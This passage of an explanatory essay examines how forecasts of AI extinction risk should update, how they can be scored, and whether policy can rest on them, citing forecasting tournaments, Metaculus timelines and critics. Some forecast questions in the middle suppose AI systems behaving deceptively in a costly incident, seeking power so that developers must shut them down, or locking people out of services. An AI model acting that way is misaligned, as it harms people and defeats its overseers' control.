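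A constant yearly risk doesn't suit AI well, because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to arrive with systems much more powerful than today's. Suppose instead that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, that it then brings a 2.5% chance of extinction within a few years, and that there is no other danger. Today's forecast is again 2%. It rises to 2.5% when AGI arrives, then falls to zero if humanity survives the next few years.

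In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The table uses these dates to show what the forecast should be at the start of each year if humanity has survived until then.

| Year | Constant yearly risk | Risk follows AGI, which hasn't arrived | Risk follows AGI, which has just arrived |
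|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 2039 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 2050 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2065 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

In this model, the forecast falls slightly each year that AGI doesn't arrive, but the forecaster knows today that it has an 80% chance of rising to 2.5% before 2100. Carlsmith points out that such a path is reasonable when the danger depends on something likely but not certain. The rise is small because the forecaster has already counted most of the risk. Someone who gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving, and extinction a 20% chance if it did, would also start at 2%, but their forecast would rise tenfold, to 20%, when AGI arrived. People who have long been sure that AGI is coming should therefore change their forecasts least when it arrives.

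### How news about AI progress should pass through

Until AGI arrives, most of the evidence will be about how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and assumes that progress will otherwise be slow:

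75% × 2% + 25% × 10% = 4%

A run of impressive new models then persuades her that rapid progress is as likely as not:

50% × 2% + 50% × 10% = 6%

Her forecast of rapid progress has doubled, but her forecast of catastrophe has risen by only half. Every ten percentage points she moves from slow to rapid progress add 0.8 percentage points to her forecast of catastrophe.

This is only an illustration, because the panel also considered a middle scenario and because the 2% and 10% are medians, which don't combine exactly. The expert with the median forecast for slow progress may not be the one with the median forecast for rapid progress, and experts who expect rapid progress may also be unusually worried about it.

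In this example, though, readers can learn something from a forecast that doesn't move. By 2031 the forecaster will know which scenario came true, and her forecast should then be near 2% or near 10%. If she still says 4%, she has either changed her mind about how dangerous one of the scenarios is or stopped paying attention. When forecasters publish conditional forecasts like these, others can later check whether they updated as they said they would.

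People may well misjudge how much to change their forecasts. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If this holds for AI, forecasts will tend to move too far after a single product launch and not far enough after a clear shift towards rapid progress.

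Carlsmith had expected chatbots to improve quickly, yet when he first used one of the latest, his gut reaction was surprise. He suggests that feelings lag behind beliefs while their subject is still abstract, as they did for young men who knew that war was terrible and were still shocked by the trenches. That seems a fair warning to people with low forecasts. But a frightening demonstration isn't always evidence, and a forecaster who had fully expected it shouldn't change her forecast.

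### Which events would change forecasters' minds?

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find out which events should move a forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Anyone who supplied one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

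The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and used quick forecasts, made in about a minute each, to select the most promising. Eight sceptical superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each selected question, and 11 worried experts each answered a random few. They estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of extinction would be if it happened. The superforecasters' initial forecasts of extinction averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged about 17%.

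The researchers scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average, as a percentage of what learning the outcome itself would remove. An event scores highly if it would change the forecast a lot and also has a fair chance of happening. These were the main results for events by 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: chance | Experts: uncertainty removed |
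|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems lock many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Biologists think a virus that could end humanity will be feasible and cheap | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| Investigators conclude that a leading lab's AI behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
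| AI systems make large purchases on their own | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

Both groups found the first event the most informative, but the superforecasters' score depends mostly on one person. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which removes 25% of the uncertainty. Without that answer, the group's average score would be about 0.5%.

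So even well-chosen events before 2030 should remove only about 1% of the uncertainty. The experts expected to learn far more from later events, with an average of 5.9% for those between 2040 and 2070. Their best question, whether the world in 2070 would still lack an AGI that passes tests of safe behaviour, scored nearly 15%. Both groups therefore expected a forecast to move very little by 2030 unless one of the rarer warning signs appeared.

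Several warning signs together would move the forecast much more. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four events: the lockout by 2030, the cheap virus by 2030, developers having to shut down an AI by 2050 because it seeks power, and an AI unintentionally killing over a million people by 2050 without an effective response. Their average forecast would be almost 11 times as high if all four happened and about 70% lower if none did.

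Among questions about events due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Questions about AI-made films and chess-playing chatbots provided almost no information. Dozens of the most popular AI questions could be resolved without giving a forecaster good reason to change her extinction forecast.

The samples were tiny, and no question's score was significantly different from another's. More worryingly, people didn't give stable answers about what would change their minds. For the 2030 events, the superforecasters' quick scores had almost no correlation with the scores they gave two months later. Everyone who judged the revenue question in the first round scored it zero, yet it came second among the 2030 events in the later round. The wording of some questions had changed, and forecasters had only a minute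 for the quick scores, but the results suggest that many forecasters don't know in advance what should change their forecasts.

Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters raised their forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five kept theirs the same. The group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. The two changes account for only about half a percentage point of that rise, and the rest probably comes from calculating the second average from the combined scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two forecasters may have responded to events or to thinking through the scenarios.

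### Arrival dates that move by decades

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved far more than forecasts of extinction. The main Metaculus question requires a single system that can pass a demanding conversation test, show expertise in many fields and do robotic tasks such as assembling a scale-model car from instructions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecast moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the forecasts from 2020 and 2024. Later forecasts come from stored copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a related question by the user Anthony (2020), and a list of Metaculus questions.

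| Forecast made | Median date for general AI | Middle half of the forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | – | 80,000 Hours |
| December 2024 | 2031 | – | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Anthony |
| 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

During 2025 the date moved later by three years, and most of that change had reversed by the 2026 copy. The limits on movement apply to probabilities, which have to stay between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that no such limit applies to the expected value of a quantity like a date, so these changes alone don't show that the forecast was erratic. A change of 26 years could be large or small, depending on how wide the initial range of plausible dates was.

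Turning the date into a yes-or-no question puts a limit on how likely such a change should be. When the median was October 2031, forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by that month. If they had given it a 10% chance a year earlier, when the median was 2057, a coherent forecaster would have thought a rise to 50% at most 20% likely. That makes the change surprising but not absurd, given how much happened in AI at the time.

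Large changes in the expected date of general AI should have only a modest effect on extinction forecasts for 2100, because even the old dates left decades for it to arrive. If all the risk follows its arrival, and the chance that it arrives by 2100 rises from 70% to 95%, an extinction forecast of 1% would rise to about 1.4%. The forecast should rise further if an earlier arrival also leaves less time to make AI safe. Steady extinction forecasts therefore don't by themselves show that forecasters ignored the change in expected dates.

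### Why a median can break the rules

The averaging rule applies to what a person expects of her own future forecasts, judged by her own probabilities. She can still expect someone else's forecast to move in a particular direction. A sceptic can coherently expect worried forecasters to lower their estimates, while they expect him to raise his.

A group's median forecast can drift predictably even if its members never change and all of them are coherent. Suppose three people are at 2%, and each is waiting for a separate report like the one described earlier, with a 10% chance of raising her forecast to 11% and a 90% chance of lowering it to 1%. The median will rise to 11% only if at least two reports are alarming, which has a 2.8% chance. Otherwise it will fall to 1%. An observer should therefore expect the median to fall to about 1.3% on average, although no member expects her own forecast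 to fall on average.

Changes in who is forecasting can produce larger shifts, such as when a contest brings in many newcomers with low forecasts. Anyone who knew about the contest could have predicted the direction of the shift.

Metaculus's forecast of extinction from any cause rose from 0.3% back to 1% within about three months in 2025. A single forecaster at 0.3% should have seen at most a 30% chance of ever returning to 1%. That limit doesn't apply to the Metaculus forecast, because it comes from a crowd whose members come and go.

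On ordinary questions, changes in the crowd's forecast are hard to predict. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* looked for momentum in the site's forecasts and found only a slight tendency for one day's change to continue the next day, mainly on the largest questions. Changes were more likely to reverse in forecasts with fewer participants, as would happen if single newcomers kept moving the forecast.

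A site could separate the two effects by publishing the change among people who forecast at both dates next to the change in the overall median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it compared the answers of the same 264 panelists nine months apart. The site could then at least apply the averaging rule to each person's own revisions and attribute the rest of the change in the median to people joining or leaving.

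## Can these forecasts be checked, and can policy rest on them?

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction from AI in time to use them, and even the final outcome would be weak evidence about who was right. Researchers have tested forecasters in other ways, but so far only on events much nearer or much more familiar than extinction. Whether governments should use these forecasts anyway depends partly on the decision they face.

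### What survival to 2100 would prove

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38% chance and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The two forecasts would earn these scores:

| Outcome in 2100 | Brier score for 0.38% | Brier score for 3% | Forecast the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.38%, by a factor of 1.03 |
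| AI has wiped out humanity | 0.992 | 0.941 | 3%, by a factor of 7.9 |

Each factor in the last column is the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the other group gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.03. A reader who began with equal trust in both groups would end the century only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters. It would take about 112 separate worlds, all surviving, to favour them by 20 to one. Extinction would be much better evidence, but few people, if any, would be left to use it.

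Forecasts of catastrophe are a little easier to test than forecasts of extinction, because most people could survive a catastrophe. A century without an AI catastrophe would favour the superforecasters' forecast of 2.13% over the experts' 12% by a factor of 1.11, while a catastrophe would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 5.6. Either outcome would be only one observation, and it could take until 2100.

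In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other rare events can't justify trusting a forecaster either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%, and who would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better score, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts under Brier scoring, or about a hundred million under logarithmic scoring, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

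Those totals are so large partly because the two forecast different events, so luck hides the tiny difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true chance below 1%. A determined organiser could collect that many questions about rare accidents, diseases and storms. Overestimation of small risks can therefore be detected in some fields, but someone who forecasts rare storms well may still know nothing about AI.

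Narayanan and Kapoor also think that logarithmic scoring, which Metaculus uses, encourages high forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they say an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range. But if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, her overall probability is the average, about 1%. She gets the best expected score by forecasting that average, so it's hard to call her forecast inflated. The penalty also couldn't be applied after extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecast.

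### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the total seems to count each deadline separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progressed faster than either group expected. These are the probabilities they had given to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

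| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But they probably reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected. Each result alone favours the experts' forecasts by a factor of only two to four. Even a factor of that size is much stronger evidence than survival to 2100 would provide.

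*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar surprise in a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters there also underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, from the company Hypermind, were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself did best.

On climate technology, the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts simply expected more from new technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters'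 on AI but less accurate on climate.

Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the educated public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

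The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because thirty-eight questions, several about the same unexpected development, measure each person's skill only roughly, and that noise would hide a modest link.

The superforecasters' errors on AI progress are a reason to raise their extinction forecast, but perhaps not by much. Even when they assumed AGI by 2070, their median forecast was only 1%. Much of their disagreement with the experts was therefore about what powerful AI would do, which testing AI on mathematics cannot settle.

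Questions that resolve in 2030 may be more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. If he does, that will favour the experts by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed the method that the tournament later used to reward long-range forecasts in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). Organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into two independent groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. The organisers can score the predictions as soon as everyone has answered, even for questions about 2100.

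The method is meant to make honest, careful work the best strategy, but lazier strategies can also succeed. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if the others know that at least one forecaster will always do the work, and all of them expect careful work to lead to the same number.

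Forecasters of extinction from AI have little reason to expect agreement. After eight weeks of careful work in the 2023 study, the two sides' forecasts were 0.12% and 20%. A participant who wanted a good reciprocal score, which rewards accurate predictions of other people's forecasts, would have needed to know which people she was predicting.

The paper's mathematical model shows another limit. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to the truth plus a random error, and more effort makes the error smaller. She wants her forecast *f* to be close both to the truth and to the average forecast, so her best choice is

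*f* = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the average forecast) / (α + π)

where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Because the errors average out to zero, her own signal is her best estimate of both quantities, and she reports it honestly.

Suppose everybody has read the same misleading essay, which raises all their signals by five percentage points. If nobody notices, each person still reports her signal, and the group's forecast is five points too high. Their reciprocal scores would be as good as if the essay had been right. A bigger prize can make people work harder, but it can't remove an error they all share.

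Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited through Prolific. Everyone forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, for a date less than four weeks away. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery unrelated to their answers. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. On another measure, which also took into account how well people judged their own uncertainty, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

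The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people nearly as well as ordinary scoring. But participants could look up recent data on all ten subjects, so extra effort brought them closer to the truth. They were also trying to match people whose skill at short-range forecasts was already known, whereas nobody has a known record of forecasting human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters who have to guess what others will say in a new tournament can now start from this tournament's published medians, 0.38% or 3%, and adjust slightly. Their answers might then converge without anyone having learned anything.

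Karger and colleagues, who invented the method, are also cautious about it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they call predictions of other people's forecasts a "silver-standard" measure and say that trust in it should depend on whether it reduces noise or bias, or predicts things that can be checked. Less volatile estimates of existential risk would be one sign of reduced noise, but an unreliable one here, because forecasters who all start from the same published number would also produce steady estimates.

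### Forecasts that waited 25 years

There are few old long-range forecasts to learn from. According to Open Philanthropy, many are too imprecise to score, and others depend on data that may no longer exist when the forecast comes due.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used better data. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 to forecast which of about 20 countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. Such changes happen slowly and have fairly well-known causes, so the forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting them.

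Experts on nuclear proliferation predicted it more accurately than the other forecasters did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a rule that always predicted the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors also grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

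This is evidence that some people can forecast some subjects 25 years ahead. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero, so forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have been recorded as zero.

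The 1997 group also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Their average answers were:

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No such attack had occurred by 2022, so the experts had the better (lower) average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. But a single attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. The paper recommends logarithmic scoring for cataclysms because it penalizes people more heavily for dismissing something that then happens.

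The experts' better record doesn't help with the later dates, because the two groups nearly agree about them. Some of that agreement may come from poor arithmetic. At a constant yearly risk, an 18% chance over 25 years becomes 55% over a century, well above the 42% the other forecasters gave. The experts' 11% becomes 37%, close to the 40% they gave.

### AI models with good short-range records

The Forecasting Research Institute, which is behind AIRO, justifies using AI models to forecast catastrophes partly by their results on ForecastBench, its test for AI and human forecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench takes some questions from data series such as share prices and others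 from prediction platforms. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median on the platform questions.

This record is very new. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still beat bots by a wide margin in Metaculus's spring 2025 contests. It also casts doubt on earlier claims that models had matched superforecasters, because researchers had tested the models on questions whose answers were already known, and those answers can leak into what a model reads.

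Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* fairly objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

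The kind of question matters more for extinction forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions settled by spring 2026 were mostly those with the shortest deadlines. A new system can appear on the main ranking after 50 days, while an extinction forecast for 2100 looks more than 500 times as far ahead.

Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the current market price for questions taken from prediction platforms. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A forecaster can sensibly copy a good market price for an election, but no good price exists for AI extinction, because Manifold's traders have little reason to correct theirs.

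Even the short-range evidence is mostly about other systems. AIRO's first four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the results the institute highlighted in July came from three other companies. AIRO's four may well forecast just as accurately on short-range questions, but their figures for 2100 would still be untested.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their 2024 essay in 2026 because, according to their new preface, talk of p(doom) was influencing public debate and policy more than ever, while the estimates had become no more rigorous. They worry about governments restricting people's freedom based on a number nobody can justify.

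Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government acting on a probability should be able to explain it to the people its policy hurts. A ban on the open release of AI models, for example, would take something from companies and users now to prevent a harm that may never come. The government can't base its explanation on past cases, because AI extinction has no suitable reference class. It could use a reliable theory to explain the probability of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory predicts whether people will lose control of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the tournament's participants mostly offered speculation, such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

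They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they think AI will change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Pooling forecasts won't cancel a bias that most forecasters share. These critics leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Placing the burden of proof there doesn't show that the true risk is low.

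The 2024 essay argues that if policymakers use any of these figures, the superforecasters' are preferable, because trained forecasters usually do better than domain experts. The tournament's later results don't support preferring them, especially on AI.

A week after Hubinger's warning, Shendruk (2026) published a more popular version of the argument, *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Shendruk calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and worries that it distracts from harms AI already causes. The essay also shows how easily such a forecast can be misreported, because it correctly quotes Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" but gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines later. A reader who remembers the 2030 date will think Hubinger expects the disaster much sooner than he said.

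### Can governments avoid using a probability?

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that calling the risk negligible is also a forecast, though a vague one. She argues that numbers make disagreements clearer, because people mean very different things by phrases such as "very unlikely". Hickman worked for Metaculus at the time and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute.

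Her own example shows this, perhaps unintentionally. Someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to an AI cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise his extinction forecast to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times his current forecast. He would probably have missed this contradiction if he had called both events "very unlikely".

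Hickman also defends forecasts that change. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators still wrote that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The changing forecast was useful because troop movements and diplomacy were good evidence about an event only weeks away. People don't agree on what would count as comparable evidence for AI extinction.

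Aryeh Englander, a reader, raised a different problem on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They planned to defend that claim in a later essay, but it requires comparing two risks, so it faces many of the difficulties they describe.

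Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of nearer milestones. So do the tournament's organisers, who think that seeing even one to five years ahead could save many lives. But milestones that matter are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, where over 1,300 forecasters put the chance at 96%. They agree with the forecast, but they think policymakers can learn very little from it because the question only requires AI to do well in graduate-level exams.

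### When different numbers lead to the same decision

A commenter on Hanania's post argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either is far too high. Whether that is right depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a measure would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is, and the world has 8.2 billion people:

| Risk without the measure | Risk removed | Deaths avoided on average |
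|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 10 million | 820 |
| 0.38% | 0.038 percentage points | 3.1 million |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 16 million |
| 17% | 1.7 percentage points | 139 million |

If the measure slowed medical research and led to one million deaths, it would save lives on balance at every risk in the table except one in a million, so superforecasters and worried experts could support the same policy. If it led to 50 million deaths, it would be worthwhile at a risk of 17% but not at 2%. Measures with small downsides, such as making companies report serious incidents, therefore require much less agreement about the risk than a long halt to AI development does.

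Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic action, and anyone who also counts all the people who might live in the future can justify almost anything. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary concern. They prefer policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks what range they mean. The question is reasonable because choosing the limits of the range also requires a judgment about probability.

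The assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth is just as uncertain as the risk itself. A policy that failed, or that shifted AI development to less careful developers, would save nobody, whichever probability in the table is correct.

### Using forecasts to compare policies

Forecasters can estimate the risk with and without a policy. Comparing the two estimates may be more useful than a single forecast, because some errors affect both. Someone whose estimates are all ten times too high can still be right that a policy would halve the risk.

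But asking forecasters for the risk if a policy passes and the risk if it doesn't can give the wrong answer about the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues use face masks as an example. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster might expect more deaths in a world with mask requirements, even if she is certain that masks save lives.

The same thing could happen with an AI treaty. Suppose a decade has a 20% chance of being alarming, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a treaty and 6% with one. Otherwise the decade is calm, and the risk is 1% without a treaty and 0.6% with one. Governments sign a treaty in 75% of alarming decades but only 5% of calm ones. A coherent forecaster would give a 4.9% chance of catastrophe if there is a treaty and 1.6% if there isn't. The treaty appears to triple the risk, even though it reduces the risk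 by 40% in both kinds of decade.

The solution is to ask what would happen if governments adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. In this example, the forecaster would answer 1.7% with a treaty and 2.8% without one. In 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters used such questions to estimate how eleven Covid policies and two combinations of policies would affect deaths. Their rankings were similar, and the researchers think the recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the teams could draw on decades of work on infectious disease. Also, an estimate for a policy that nobody adopts can never be scored in the ordinary way. The same limit applies to the preliminary AI forecasts for different policies that the Forecasting Research Institute included in its launch of AIRO.

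### When a low forecast assumes that governments will act

Most forecasts of extinction from AI don't specify what governments will do, so forecasters have to include their own guess. Another commenter on Hanania's post pointed out that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Using those forecasts to argue against regulation would then be circular. Three of the worried participants in the 2023 study did lower their forecasts because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

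Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% if governments do nothing and 0.5% if they act, and a forecaster thinks they are 90% likely to act. Her forecast is then 0.95%. A minister who reads "about 1%" and decides that no action is necessary has misunderstood the forecast, because the risk without action is 5%.

If governments respond to the published forecast, there may be no correct number to publish. Suppose they act only when the forecast is at least 2%, and acting lowers the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Any forecast below 2% would then be too low, because governments wouldn't act, and any forecast of 2% or more would be too high, because they would.

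A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this made probabilities useless for AI policy. Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and future warming assuming no special effort to cut emissions. AI has no such natural starting point, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. An estimate of the risk without any safety work would therefore describe a world nobody expects. But forecasters could start from existing laws and company practices, and give one probability if governments add nothing to them and another if they adopt a specific rule. The minister in the example could then compare the drop from 5% to 0.5% with the cost of the rule.
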